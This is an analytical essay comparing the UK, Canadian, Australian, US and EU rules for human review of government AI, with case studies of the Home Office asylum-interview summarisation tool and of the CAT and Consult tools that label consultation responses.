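The Digital Transformation Agency's Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government sets the binding rules for Australian federal agencies. Its second version took effect in December 2025. Agencies must appoint accountable officials, publish a statement about how they use AI, train their staff, keep a register of AI uses, and assess the impact of uses that meet the policy's risk criteria. The policy focuses on who is responsible for a tool and lets each agency decide much of how human review is designed.

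Agencies' own promises therefore matter a good deal. The social services department promises to check every output, and an auditor could test that by looking at how staff work. The workplace regulator's statement that its systems are "strictly advisory" would still be true if no one checked their outputs.

### The American memorandum

The main US rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued it on 3 April 2025 to replace one from the previous year. Agencies were still using the memorandum's high-impact category in the federal inventory that the office released in April 2026.

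Whether AI is high-impact depends on the "principal basis" test, and the memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume meet it. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision and the reason for it.

An agency must test a high-impact system before deployment, in conditions that reflect real use, and complete an impact assessment that compares the system with the agency's existing process. According to National Law Review's summary of the oversight duty, the agency must also train people and put safeguards in place for human intervention. People affected by a decision must have access to a remedy or an appeal. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must stop it safely.

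This last duty makes M-25-21 stricter on paper than the British framework, which mentions the option of not using a risky system but does not require anyone to switch one off. M-25-21 also has broader exceptions. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer has certified it, people can opt out where possible, and the agency applies the safeguards where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must reconsider each waiver every year and cannot delegate the power to grant waivers. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the rules on high-impact AI.

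Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document their safeguards. In that month's inventory, the entries for most deployed high-impact systems lacked some of this information. An agency may have had a safeguard and not reported it, or may have compiled its entry before the deadline. Still, outsiders could not tell from the inventory whether most of these systems met the conditions for staying in use. The budget office can ask agencies to explain themselves, but the public cannot sue under the memorandum because it gives them no rights.

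### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides the work of overseeing a high-risk system between its developer and the public body that uses it. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and examining asylum applications.

Article 14 is mainly for developers. They have to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to:

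- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output with too little checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires the public body to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* treats this as an advance on the GDPR's more general requirement for meaningful human involvement. The body must also give these people the necessary support, follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

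The division makes sense, because a benefits office cannot add an override button to software it bought, and a developer cannot decide how many officials the office employs. But it also lets each blame the other. If reviewers approve nearly everything, the developer can point to the warning about automation bias in its instructions, and the office can point to its training course. Neither article requires them to measure how many wrong outputs the reviewers catch.

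The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The Act also exempts some tools in listed areas from the high-risk category. A tool can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for someone else's assessment, as long as it does not profile people. The developer of a tool that summarises medical letters could make a fairly good case that it only does preparatory work, provided officials go on to read the letters rather than deciding from the summaries.

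None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Agence Europe's *EU27 refines position in third draft proposal on revision of AI Act* had reported the same dates from an earlier draft. A European benefits office therefore has another year before it must comply with Article 26. But the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, like the UK GDPR tests, already apply.

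### How the rules compare

| | UK framework and playbook | Canadian directive | Australian policy and framework | US memorandum M-25-21 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Significant effects, high-risk decisions or any LLM output | A score at Level III or IV | The agency's own assessment | Output is a principal basis for a decision affecting rights or safety | A use on the high-risk list |
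| Timing of review | At the final decision; open for LLM outputs | During the process and at the final decision | Left to the agency | Left to the agency | While the system is in use |
| Reviewer's competence | Able to identify risks and intervene | Documentation, then courses, then repeated courses as the level rises | General AI training | Training for staff | Competence, training and authority |
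| Evidence demanded | Records of roles, decisions and degree of automation | Published impact assessment; peer review from Level II | Public statement, register and impact assessment | Test before deployment and impact assessment | Technical documentation and logs |
| Exceptions | Chatbots and other instant-response tools | Some institutions, national security and approved exceptions | Defence and intelligence | Pilots, waivers and intelligence agencies | Minor procedural or preparatory tools that do not profile people |
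| Enforcement | Named senior owners | Treasury Board measures | Accountable officials | Budget office reviews and a duty to stop non-compliant use | Regulators, with fines for public bodies if the member state allows them |

All five frameworks are weakest in the evidence row. A department can produce everything listed there without knowing its reviewers' catch rate, the share of wrong outputs they correct. Pre-deployment testing in the United States comes closest to measuring this rate, because an agency could test the tool and its reviewers together. If it tests only the tool, it learns how many errors the reviewers will face but not how many they will miss.

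Automation bias gets little attention outside the EU. The AI Act names it, and Australia's framework describes much the same problem, which it calls over-reliance. The British framework's passage on human oversight, Principle 4 of the playbook, and Canada's 2023 directive do not mention it. Neither does the 2024 Canadian draft, though it would have had people review outputs for accuracy. Ben Green, who surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argues that such policies depend on people doing a job that research suggests they do badly.

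Article 14 requires developers to make it possible for reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, which could mean a warning in the manual. Awareness may not achieve much by itself, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still have it, particularly late in a long shift.

None of the five frameworks sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time for a review. Only the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches specifies a number of reviewers. Article 26's "necessary support" could be read to include enough colleagues and hours, but it also leaves public bodies free to organise their own resources. The EDPS (2026), the data protection regulator for the EU's own institutions, advises that high-risk processing needs more formal and robust oversight than low-risk processing, with clear definitions, documentation and training. This advice is sound, but an office could follow it and still give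 each official only three minutes per file.

No single minimum would suit every tool, but a framework could require each department to work out how long a proper check takes, multiply that time by the expected number of cases and show that it has enough staff. The law firm DLA Piper warns that in high-volume settings a tool meant to support decisions can end up making them, and recommends that organisations record and analyse overrides, and use them to improve the system.

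### The dispute over Homeland Security

Critics such as Froude argue that the US Department of Homeland Security keeps surveillance tools out of the high-impact category by pointing to the people who act on the tools' output. This can happen when a framework's safeguards depend on how much a human contributes. Froude's example of the border tower is a useful test of M-25-21's wording.

If the tower only issues alerts, as the department argues in its inventory, an agent still has to look at the situation and decide what to do. If the agent then stops someone, the stop is based on what the agent saw rather than on the alert, which only prompted the agent to look.

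M-25-21 states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so the department cannot rely on an agent's presence alone to argue that its use is not high-impact. But a footnote adds that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact area without being high-impact itself, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. The department can therefore argue that its case rests on what the alert contributes to the decision, not on the agent's presence.

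Much of the disagreement depends on which decision one considers. An agent deciding whether to detain someone has other evidence, including their own observations, but an agent deciding where to drive may have only the alert. Froude's point that agents cannot watch the whole border is about this earlier decision, and she is probably right that the output is a principal basis for it. The department could reply that sending an agent to a place has no significant effect on anyone's rights until the agent does something there. That reply is weaker if an encounter with an armed officer usually follows, and stronger if most alerts turn out to be animals or ranchers and the agent leaves.

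The department could help settle this by publishing how often agents respond to an alert, how often they then stop someone, and how often they make stops in the same area without an alert. If nearly all stops began with an alert, it would be hard to argue that the alerts were a minor factor. A description of the tower's function cannot answer the question, because it does not show how much agents depend on what the software produces.

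The classification determines whether anyone has to look for such evidence. M-25-21 requires only high-impact tools to undergo testing before deployment, an impact assessment and an independent review before the agency accepts the risk. An agency that wrongly assumes its staff exercise independent judgement can therefore use that assumption to avoid the assessment that might have disproved it.

Agencies across the government relied on the principal-basis test for most of the reclassifications that Brookings traced. Some of those decisions may well be correct. Treating every alert as high-impact would also burden agencies with assessments of trivial tools, the sort of bureaucracy that M-25-21 directs them to remove.

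Canada's directive, by contrast, covers tools that give an officer a score, a summary or a reason to investigate, whether or not the officer has other evidence. A department must complete a questionnaire about the tool even if a person makes the final decision, but tools that score low on the questionnaire face much lighter requirements. The department can argue about the answers, but it must publish the result before the tool goes live.

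## Checking a summary: the Home Office asylum interview tool

Britain's Data and AI Ethics Framework tells teams to have someone verify the output of any LLM tool, but doesn't specify whether the checker must read the source material. Someone who reads only a summary may notice an invented fact if it looks odd, but can't see that a fact has been left out.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, faces this problem when deciding asylum claims. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses an LLM to turn the transcript of a claimant's interview into a short document for the official deciding the claim. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more.

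### Why omissions are hard to find

In an invented example, a man says on page 12 of his transcript that police held him for two days after a protest. On page 41, when the interviewer asks about a scar, he says officers came back a month later, held him again and burned his arm. The summary reads: "Police detained the claimant for two days after a protest. His brother is a judge."

The summary mentions a brother, but the man never did. An official surprised by this detail can discover the mistake in seconds by searching the transcript for "brother". Page 12 of the transcript confirms the sentence about the protest, so an official who checks that sentence will trust the summary more, but still won't know about the burn, which the summary omits.

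Checking a summary for omissions also takes more reading than checking the statements it makes. If a summary makes 20 statements, an official can check them all by finding 20 passages, which might fill six of the 50 pages. Any omitted facts are probably in the other 44 pages, so the official would have to read those as well.

Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is not always an error. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against the tool, uses this point to argue that the software selects the information officials use to decide claims. An asylum official has to consider every fact that bears on whether the claimant's fear of persecution is well founded, and a fact's importance may depend on something outside the transcript. For example, the name of a village can seem irrelevant until the official learns which militia controlled it. To judge an omission,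 a reviewer therefore needs to know what is missing and why it might matter.

### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes how the department first tried the tool. The department picked two decision-making units because they were available. In May and June 2024, 60 officials worked with summaries (the test group) and 15 without (the comparison group). The same units ran a second round in September and October, with 45 officials in the test group and 15 in the comparison group. The officials logged their own cases, 334 in the test groups and 95 in the comparison groups.

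Officials with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript. That implies a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one.

Technical specialists checked every summary before an official could use it. They removed 9% because the summaries were inaccurate or lacked information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The 23-minute saving is in officials' time and does not subtract the time the specialists spent.

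After the first round, 26 officials answered a survey. Most said the summary helped them understand a case quickly (77%) and that they would keep using the tool (65%), but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office also reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people if that figure comes from the same survey. Only six officials answered the survey after the second round, and the department left their answers out.

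The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. An official who doubted a statement had to search the transcript for its source. Some of those interviewed, probably the ones who had tried to check, said the lack of references meant they saved little time.

Assessors judged the quality of decisions by reviewing a dip-sample, a small selection of finished cases. A similar share of decisions passed in both groups, and the assessors did not attribute any failures to the tool. The Home Office did not publish the sample size or the pass rates.

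### What the pilot could show about over-reliance

The pilot is reasonable evidence that summaries speed up the work, although officials reported their own times. It is much weaker evidence on whether officials trust the summaries too much. Specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be faulty, so an official who trusted every summary would usually have done as well as one who checked them all. The pilot therefore could not measure how often officials catch errors.

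The Home Office used interviews to check for over-reliance, including 11 after the second round. None of the officials felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, or that it could, since it did not replace any stage of the process. But officials who overlook a fact because the summary omitted it do not know they missed it, so they cannot mention it in an interview. A summary can also change how an official reads the transcript, even if it does not replace that reading.

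The dip-sample is better evidence in principle because it did not depend on officials' knowledge of their own habits. However, it tested decisions that officials had made using screened summaries. An assessor would also have to read the transcript to notice that an official had decided a case without taking page 41 into account, and a small sample could easily contain no such case.

The 9% of summaries that specialists removed would have made good test material. The Home Office could have given officials transcripts from closed cases, along with a mix of rejected and sound summaries, and measured the share of faults they noticed. Comparing their decisions with those of a second group given only the transcripts would have shown whether the summaries changed decisions. Because the cases were closed, no claimant would have been at risk.

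The department acknowledged that the pilots were small and the two units might not be typical. It recommended fixing the known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy closely in the early stages, and doing a full evaluation afterwards.

### The live service

The tool went live on 27 April 2026, about three months later than planned. On 10 April, an MP had asked about the error rates of AI tools in asylum work. The minister responsible gave the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% in a written answer to Parliament, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026).

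Another question was whether the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied on 28 April that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a case. He said the department regularly checked the quality of interviews and decisions and was setting up ways for staff to give feedback on the tool. He did not mention anyone screening each summary, as specialists had done in the pilot.

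Specialists now check only a sample of the tool's summaries. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation drawing on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests, they examined about 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The sample contained 203 summaries, of which 22% failed, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a report by the immigration law information service EIN. At a second stage, specialists examined 56 summaries and 30 failed, or about 15% of the original sample.

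The 0.3% is a rough estimate based on an estimated 70,000 cases over the four months, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Even if the tool produced only 7,000 summaries, specialists would have checked fewer than 3% of them.

Open Rights Group compares the failure rates with the pilot's 9% and concludes that the live tool does worse. That may be true, but the specialists may have used a different standard or picked summaries that already looked doubtful. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) also reports 139 passes and 45 failures, which leaves 19 of the 203 summaries without a stated result.

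The exact rate of faulty summaries matters less than a change in how they are handled. In the pilot, specialists removed the faulty summaries they found before officials could read them. In the live service, almost every summary goes to an official without that check, so the official has to find any mistakes.

The marking form is also weak on omissions. Illingworth found that specialists score each summary on five criteria, including whether it left out the interview's most important facts. But a summary fails only if they judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for factual consistency. A specialist could fail a summary with a serious gap as not useful, but a summary that leaves out a second detention could also get a poor score for relevance and still pass.

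Officials can report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If 15% of summaries were faulty, there would have been roughly 10,000 bad ones among 70,000, or 1,000 among 7,000. Officials may have noticed some of the errors that went unreported, because a busy official who spots a mistake may ignore the summary and work from the transcript. Illingworth rightly treats the figure as evidence about the inbox, not the summaries. The Home Office still needs another way to find out how many errors its officials notice.

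### The reading dilemma

Ministers have to defend the claims that the tool saves time and that officials still read everything, but it is difficult to hold both.

1. The tool is worth having because it cuts the time officials spend on transcripts.
2. An official can rule out an important omission only by reading the whole transcript.
3. An official who reads the whole transcript with normal care spends as long on it as before, plus the time it takes to read the summary.
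4. An official who reads only part of the transcript saves time, but cannot find a fact that is missing from both the summary and the pages they read.
5. The tool therefore cannot both save time and leave the official able to check it fully.

Illingworth argues that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces it. Tony Vaughan, a Labour MP and barrister, took a similar view before the rollout, saying that AI "can never be a substitute for reading all the documents" (quoted in Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*).

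The third premise is the easiest to attack. A reader who already knows the outline of a story can follow the transcript faster, particularly when it jumps between dates and places. Officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher on the basis of the claim, which would help someone returning to an interview after several weeks. Reviewing a transcript also involves more than reading it once. If a summary spares an official from leafing back to work out who a cousin is, it saves time even when the official reads every page.

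More efficient reading probably accounts for some of the 23 minutes saved. For it to account for all of them, officials would have had to cover the same material nearly 50% faster, in 49 minutes instead of 72. The pilot logs recorded how long officials spent but not which pages they read, so it is impossible to tell from the logs whether officials read more efficiently or skipped material.

Officials who read faster may also read less carefully where care is needed. An official who expects one detention may read page 41 as more detail about that detention, especially if the man does not give a date. This would be automation bias. Reading the transcript first would reduce the risk, but then the summary could not guide the official's reading.

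Adding references to the summary would be more practical. If each sentence linked to its source page, an official could check 20 statements quickly and easily find inventions and most distortions. The Home Office said in 2025 that it could revisit its decision to leave references out, and it has little excuse not to. But the links would not point to anything the summary omits. They might even make omissions more dangerous if officials come to assume that checking the links is enough to check the summary.

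Software could instead highlight the parts of the transcript that the summary does not draw on. This would direct an official's attention better than links alone. The official could skim some of the highlighted parts, such as greetings, breaks and repeated questions. But with a 50-page transcript and a one-page summary, there would still be a lot to read, which would take up much of the time the summary saves.

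A stronger objection is that the whole argument compares the tool with an ideal reader. Officials without AI also get tired, skim and forget. If an official has only 49 minutes, reading with a good summary may well be safer than reading without one. On this view, the Home Office needs to show only that officials make decisions at least as good as before, not that they catch every omission.

That is the right comparison, and the dip-sample was meant to make it, but it covered only screened summaries. A tool's errors can also be more consistent than those of a group of officials. One official may overlook an answer about a scar that another would pick up, but a tool that tends to leave out late answers about injuries would do so across thousands of cases.

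A better model would also help. The live tool uses GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since improved on several times. If the error rate were low enough, reading only part of the transcript could be a sensible risk. But claimants would then rely mainly on the software's accuracy for protection, and the Home Office would need to measure that accuracy, including omissions, far more thoroughly than it has.

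The department could also have someone else check the summaries. Specialists did this in the pilot, but it took up their time. The claimant is a more promising checker. The man in the example does not need to read 50 pages to notice that a summary of his life leaves out the day police burned him. Claimants can already correct the record of their interview, as Illingworth points out, but they never see the summary. Showing it to them would take time, many claimants would need an interpreter, and some would dispute harmless wording. Those drawbacks seem modest for a check that can find omissions without a second full reading.

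It is also unclear whether the tool has made the asylum system faster. According to EIN, Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Staffing, policy changes and the mix of cases could all explain this, so the figures do not show that the tool slowed decisions. But ministers cannot cite overall output as proof that the time saved in the pilot carried over to the wider system.

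### The legal opinion and the government's answer

In March 2026, before the summarisation tool went live, three barristers examined it for the campaign group Open Rights Group. EIN names them as Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. Their commissioned opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, concludes that parts of the Home Office's practice are likely to be unlawful. This is a legal argument, and no court has ruled on it.

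Several of the barristers' points concern officials who rely on the summary instead of the transcript. These officials may fail to consider important evidence that the summary omits, or may base a decision on a material error of fact in the summary. Where a claimant fears torture, an assessment with these weaknesses might also lack the rigour that Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The barristers found no clear guidance for officials to consider all the original material, and no adequate technical measures or audits to ensure they did.

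The minister's statement in April that officials must read all the evidence partly answers this. If officials do so carefully, a bad summary is much less likely to affect the outcome. But Alsherif and Deen (2026) complain in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a June briefing, that caseworkers do not have to verify AI outputs against the source material. Both statements can be true. An official can read the whole transcript without comparing it with the summary, then work from the summary when writing the decision because it is shorter.

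The duty to read is also hard to enforce. Norris said the quality checks cover whether the official considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim. An assessor can tell from a decision letter whether it mentions a document, but not whether the official read all 50 pages of an interview. A log of which pages the official opened would be better evidence, though it would not prove careful reading.

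Other points in the opinion hold even if every official reads every page. The barristers argue that claimants are entitled, as a matter of fairness, to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims and to see the result. They also argue that it is a breach of data protection law if the tool summarises someone's personal information inaccurately and the person has no chance to correct it. The Home Office could reply that the summary is only a working aid, like an official's own notes. That argument would be stronger if officials wrote the summaries themselves, because they would then know what they had left out.

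The government still does not give claimants details of its processes or tools, and Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* records its answer that AI has not changed this. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, confirmed in August that the department does not specifically tell claimants about its use of AI.

The barristers also objected that the department had published no equality impact assessment, so nobody outside could judge whether it had met its legal duty on equality. Norris answered in April that the department had completed equality and data protection assessments before the pilots began, and intended to publish an updated equality assessment once both asylum tools were in operation. Outsiders therefore still had no assessment to examine.

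According to Alsherif and Deen, the Home Office also confirmed that it had not followed the principles of the government's AI playbook, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots finished before the playbook came out in February 2025, but the rollout happened afterwards, so the timing does not excuse the lack of screening or references in the live service.

The Home Office's asylum tools may face outside scrutiny. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays WIRED's report that the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration has asked Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections. The inspector would not confirm any topics but recalled finding last year that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools varied. The Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors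 performance and would publish updated evaluations. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office has no plans for an independent audit.

### Policy search and a missing country note

The Home Office's other asylum tool, Asylum Policy Search, is a chat assistant that finds and summarises official information about claimants' home countries. All asylum decision-makers have had it since July 2025. In a pilot with 50 users and 30 officials in a comparison group, it saved an average of 37 minutes per case. Users thought it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries, and 79% of those surveyed were confident its answers matched the official notes.

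Confidence does not measure accuracy, and the Home Office did not publish an error rate for this tool. But checking is easier here because the answers come with references and officials are supposed to open the full country note before relying on it. Facts can still be omitted, either when someone writes the note, which summarises other evidence, or when the tool summarises the note. Norris said in April that specialists were still testing the tool, but Turley confirmed in August that testing had stopped, according to EIN.

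A recent case shows that an unchecked reference can pass from an official decision into a court ruling. A Moroccan woman sought asylum for herself and her child, saying she had fled a forced marriage, rape and serious violence. The Home Office refused, citing a country note on Morocco dated July 2021, and a first judge relied on the same note to dismiss her appeal. On 14 July 2026, a judge in the Upper Tribunal, which hears further appeals, found that no such note seemed ever to have existed. *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (Betty de G., 2026), a news article based on reporting by The Guardian, describes the ruling.

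The judge thought the refusal letter had features consistent with the use of AI and that the reference might be a hallucination, but stressed that this was unproven. An official could also have mistyped a date or copied an error from another letter, and the article does not link the reference to either of the Home Office's asylum tools. A false reference is among the easiest errors to catch, because anyone who tries to open the document will fail. The official who issued the refusal apparently did not try, and the first judge also accepted the reference.

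The Upper Tribunal judge compared using the note to using false evidence and found the procedure unfair. When questioned, the Home Office produced a different internal note, which it had never given to the tribunal. That note did not conclude that Morocco was safe for a woman in her position.

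## Checking a classification: tools that sort consultation responses

Labels on consultation responses are usually easier to check than summaries of asylum interviews. An answer to a consultation question is often only 30 or 40 words long, so a reviewer can see the whole answer and every available label on one screen. An official who checks an interview summary may have to search 50 pages for something the summary left out.

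The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year to ask for views on its plans, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Analysts traditionally read a sample of the answers, list the recurring themes, and then record which themes each answer mentions. This can take months and cost up to £100,000 per consultation, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

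Two government tools now use LLMs for most of this work. The Incubator for AI, a team in DSIT, built Consult for use across government. The Department for Transport (DfT) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) for DfT's own consultations. CAT has analysed 200,000 responses. The Incubator is still testing Consult on a few live consultations and plans to roll it out more widely in 2027.

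### How the tools find and assign themes

In an invented example, a learner driver answers a question about booking driving tests: "I waited six months. The only early slots came from a reseller who wanted £200."

According to the official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Consult first groups the answers by whether they agree with the proposal. An LLM then lists the themes in one batch of answers at a time. Further prompts merge duplicate themes and reword them neutrally, so "tests are a rip-off" might become "cost to learners". Officials who work on the policy review the list and can add, drop, merge, split or rename themes. Once they approve it, the LLM assigns each answer every theme that applies, which for the learner's answer might be "long waits" and "resellers".

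The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar process with more repetition. CAT runs several LLM passes over the same answers, then merges the lists of themes. It shuffles the answers each time because a model's results can depend on where a text falls in a long input. It also produces a separate list of "golden insights", points that few people make but that could matter to policy. After officials have approved the themes, several LLMs label each answer, and CAT applies a theme only if a majority of them assign it.

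Both tools have people approve the list of themes before the labelling starts, because errors in the list carry over into the labelling. If nobody notices that a theme such as "cost to learners" is missing, no answer can get that label.

The tools give these people different evidence, though. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Scottish Government used Consult in a consultation on cosmetic procedures such as injections. Officials at first saw three typical answers for each theme, and later ten. These help an official judge whether a theme is well worded, but they would not include an answer that fits no theme. CAT's reviewers read a random sample of answers alongside the list, so they have a fair chance of finding a point that the list lacks.

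The Scottish officials found it hard to approve the themes. Each round of changes was as difficult as the last, and they worried that the list had to be perfect because they could not edit it afterwards. When reviewers later checked the labels, they marked 14% of answers as "Other", meaning the answer raised something not on the list. Consult used that label 47 times and the reviewers used it 793 times. Some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes, or a way to record a negative tone. But the officials also concluded that Consult's longer first list had covered most of the points marked "Other", and that they should have trusted it more and changed less.

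### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose Consult gives the learner's answer theme A (long waits) and theme B (resellers). A reviewer thinks it should also have theme C (cost to learners). If the reviewer is right:

- **Precision** is 2/2, or 1, because both of the tool's labels are correct.
- **Recall** is 2/3, or about 0.67, because the tool found two of the three correct labels.
- **F1** combines them in a single score, the harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here that is 2 × 1 × 0.67 ÷ 1.67, which comes to 0.8.

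The harmonic mean stays low unless precision and recall are both high. If the tool ticked all 15 themes on a list, it would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 3/15 and its F1 would be 0.33. The evaluations of both tools calculate F1 for each answer and average the scores, so a long answer with many themes counts no more than a short one.

F1 measures how closely two sets of labels match, regardless of which set is correct. If one set is A and B and the other is A, B and C, the score is 0.8 whichever set is the reviewer's. Evaluators can therefore also use F1 to compare two people. But if the tool and the reviewer both miss theme C and choose only A and B, the score is 1 and the results don't show the tool's error.

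### CAT's results with and without its answers in view

DfT tested CAT's labels in two ways. In the blind evaluation, people labelled the answers without seeing CAT's output. In the live pilots, social researchers reviewed a random sample of CAT's labels and changed any they disagreed with. The department then compared CAT's original labels with the human labels.

| | Blind evaluation | Live pilots |
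|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Answers | 9,098 | 720 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Most of the difference comes from precision. People who couldn't see CAT's labels often left out ones it had assigned, while people who could see them nearly always kept them.

One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer you see. A reviewer who would never have thought of "resellers" may still find it plausible enough to leave ticked. The Department for Transport acknowledges this risk in its live results. Another explanation, more favourable to CAT, is that people who label hundreds of answers miss things, and a reviewer who sees "resellers" ticked may realise that it applies. In that case, the live labels are more accurate than the blind ones, and CAT's higher score is justified.

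The lists of themes show much the same pattern. In the blind test, CAT found 75% of the themes that people had identified, and people had identified only half of the themes on CAT's list. In the live pilots, CAT's first list contained 90% of the themes on the final list, and reviewers kept 91% of CAT's themes with little or no change.

It is impossible to tell how much of either gap comes from anchoring, because the blind and live tests of the labels used different questions and different people. Eight of the 11 blind questions came from datasets that the Turing Institute had built with paid online workers, three of whom labelled each answer. Six of the seven live questions were about booking driving tests, and the seventh came from a transport survey of people in Kharkiv, Ukraine. The driving-test answers were short, and the people checking them knew the policy area. DfT had also upgraded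 the model by then, and it thinks this helped CAT find the right themes on those questions.

The tests of the theme lists did use the same source, a call for ideas on integrated transport. CAT found an average of 75% of people's themes on three of the call's questions in the blind test, and 84% on 19 questions in the live pilot, a gap of nine percentage points rather than 15. The comparison is still loose, because an LLM decided which themes matched in the blind test, while the department counted reviewers' changes in the live pilot.

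DfT's checks on its own researchers suggest that seeing someone else's label first can raise agreement even without AI. Two researchers separately labelled 50 answers to one question and scored 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and has a maximum of 1. To save time on two other questions, one researcher labelled all the answers and the other reviewed a tenth of them. Their agreement was 0.99, probably on the same measure. But those questions may have been easier, since CAT also did well on them.

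CAT's kappa with a researcher was 0.60 on the question that the researchers labelled separately, below the 0.77 between the two people. On the Kharkiv question, where reviewers started from CAT's labels, its kappa was 0.92, compared with 0.75 between people. Each comparison covers only 50 answers. On the eight questions labelled by paid workers who had not seen CAT's output, CAT agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with each other. CAT is probably about as good as an ordinary paid labeller, but the 0.93 is weak evidence that it matches an expert.

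DfT could settle much of this with little work by having another researcher label the same 720 answers without seeing CAT's output. The questions and the model would be unchanged, so they could not explain any difference in F1.

### Consult on the Pathways to Work consultation

Pathways to Work was DWP's consultation on reforming health and disability benefits. DWP wanted to know whether it could use Consult for the full set of responses, so 125 people reviewed the tool's labels on 87,738 answers to 17 questions. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes two phases. In the first, two people reviewed each of 17,000 answers. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes, and one person reviewed each of the other 70,738.

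In the single-review phase, reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged for 73% of answers, and F1 between Consult and the reviewer was 0.816. In the double-review phase, the two reviewers chose identical labels for 65% of answers, and F1 between them was 0.710. The Incubator concludes that Consult's labelling is at least as good as a human process.

But both people in the double review had seen Consult's labels before choosing their own, so the 0.710 does not measure how far two people would agree without them. If both tended to keep the tool's labels, they would agree with each other more than two blind reviewers would.

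The design also gives Consult an advantage. Both reviewers start from Consult's labels and make their own changes, so each differs from Consult only where they changed a label themselves, but they can differ from each other wherever either made a change. If each reviewer keeps Consult's labels for 73% of answers, and they choose which to change independently, both will keep the labels for only 53% of answers (0.73 × 0.73). Unless they often make the same changes, the reviewers will match each other less often than either matches Consult, however good or bad its labels are.

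The median review took 19 seconds, which may be enough. Answers reviewed in 10 to 20 seconds averaged 33 words, which most people can read in about eight seconds. Reviewers spent longer on longer answers and made more changes to them. They also added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498, so they were able to find omissions. Omissions are easier to find here than when checking a summary, because the evidence for a missing label is on the screen.

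The 19 seconds does not measure how many wrong labels the reviewers missed. The Incubator did not plant known errors or compare the reviewed labels with labels assigned by people who had not seen the tool's, so nobody can work out what share of the wrong labels the reviewers caught.

Results varied widely for a campaign's responses to the same consultation. When two people reviewed each answer, Consult's F1 was about 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other, while the reviewers' F1 against each other was about 0.48. When one person reviewed each answer in the next phase, Consult's F1 rose to about 0.86. The Incubator for AI finds this encouraging but does not explain the increase. The double-review scores suggest that anchoring has limits, because these reviewers had also seen Consult's labels and still changed many of them.

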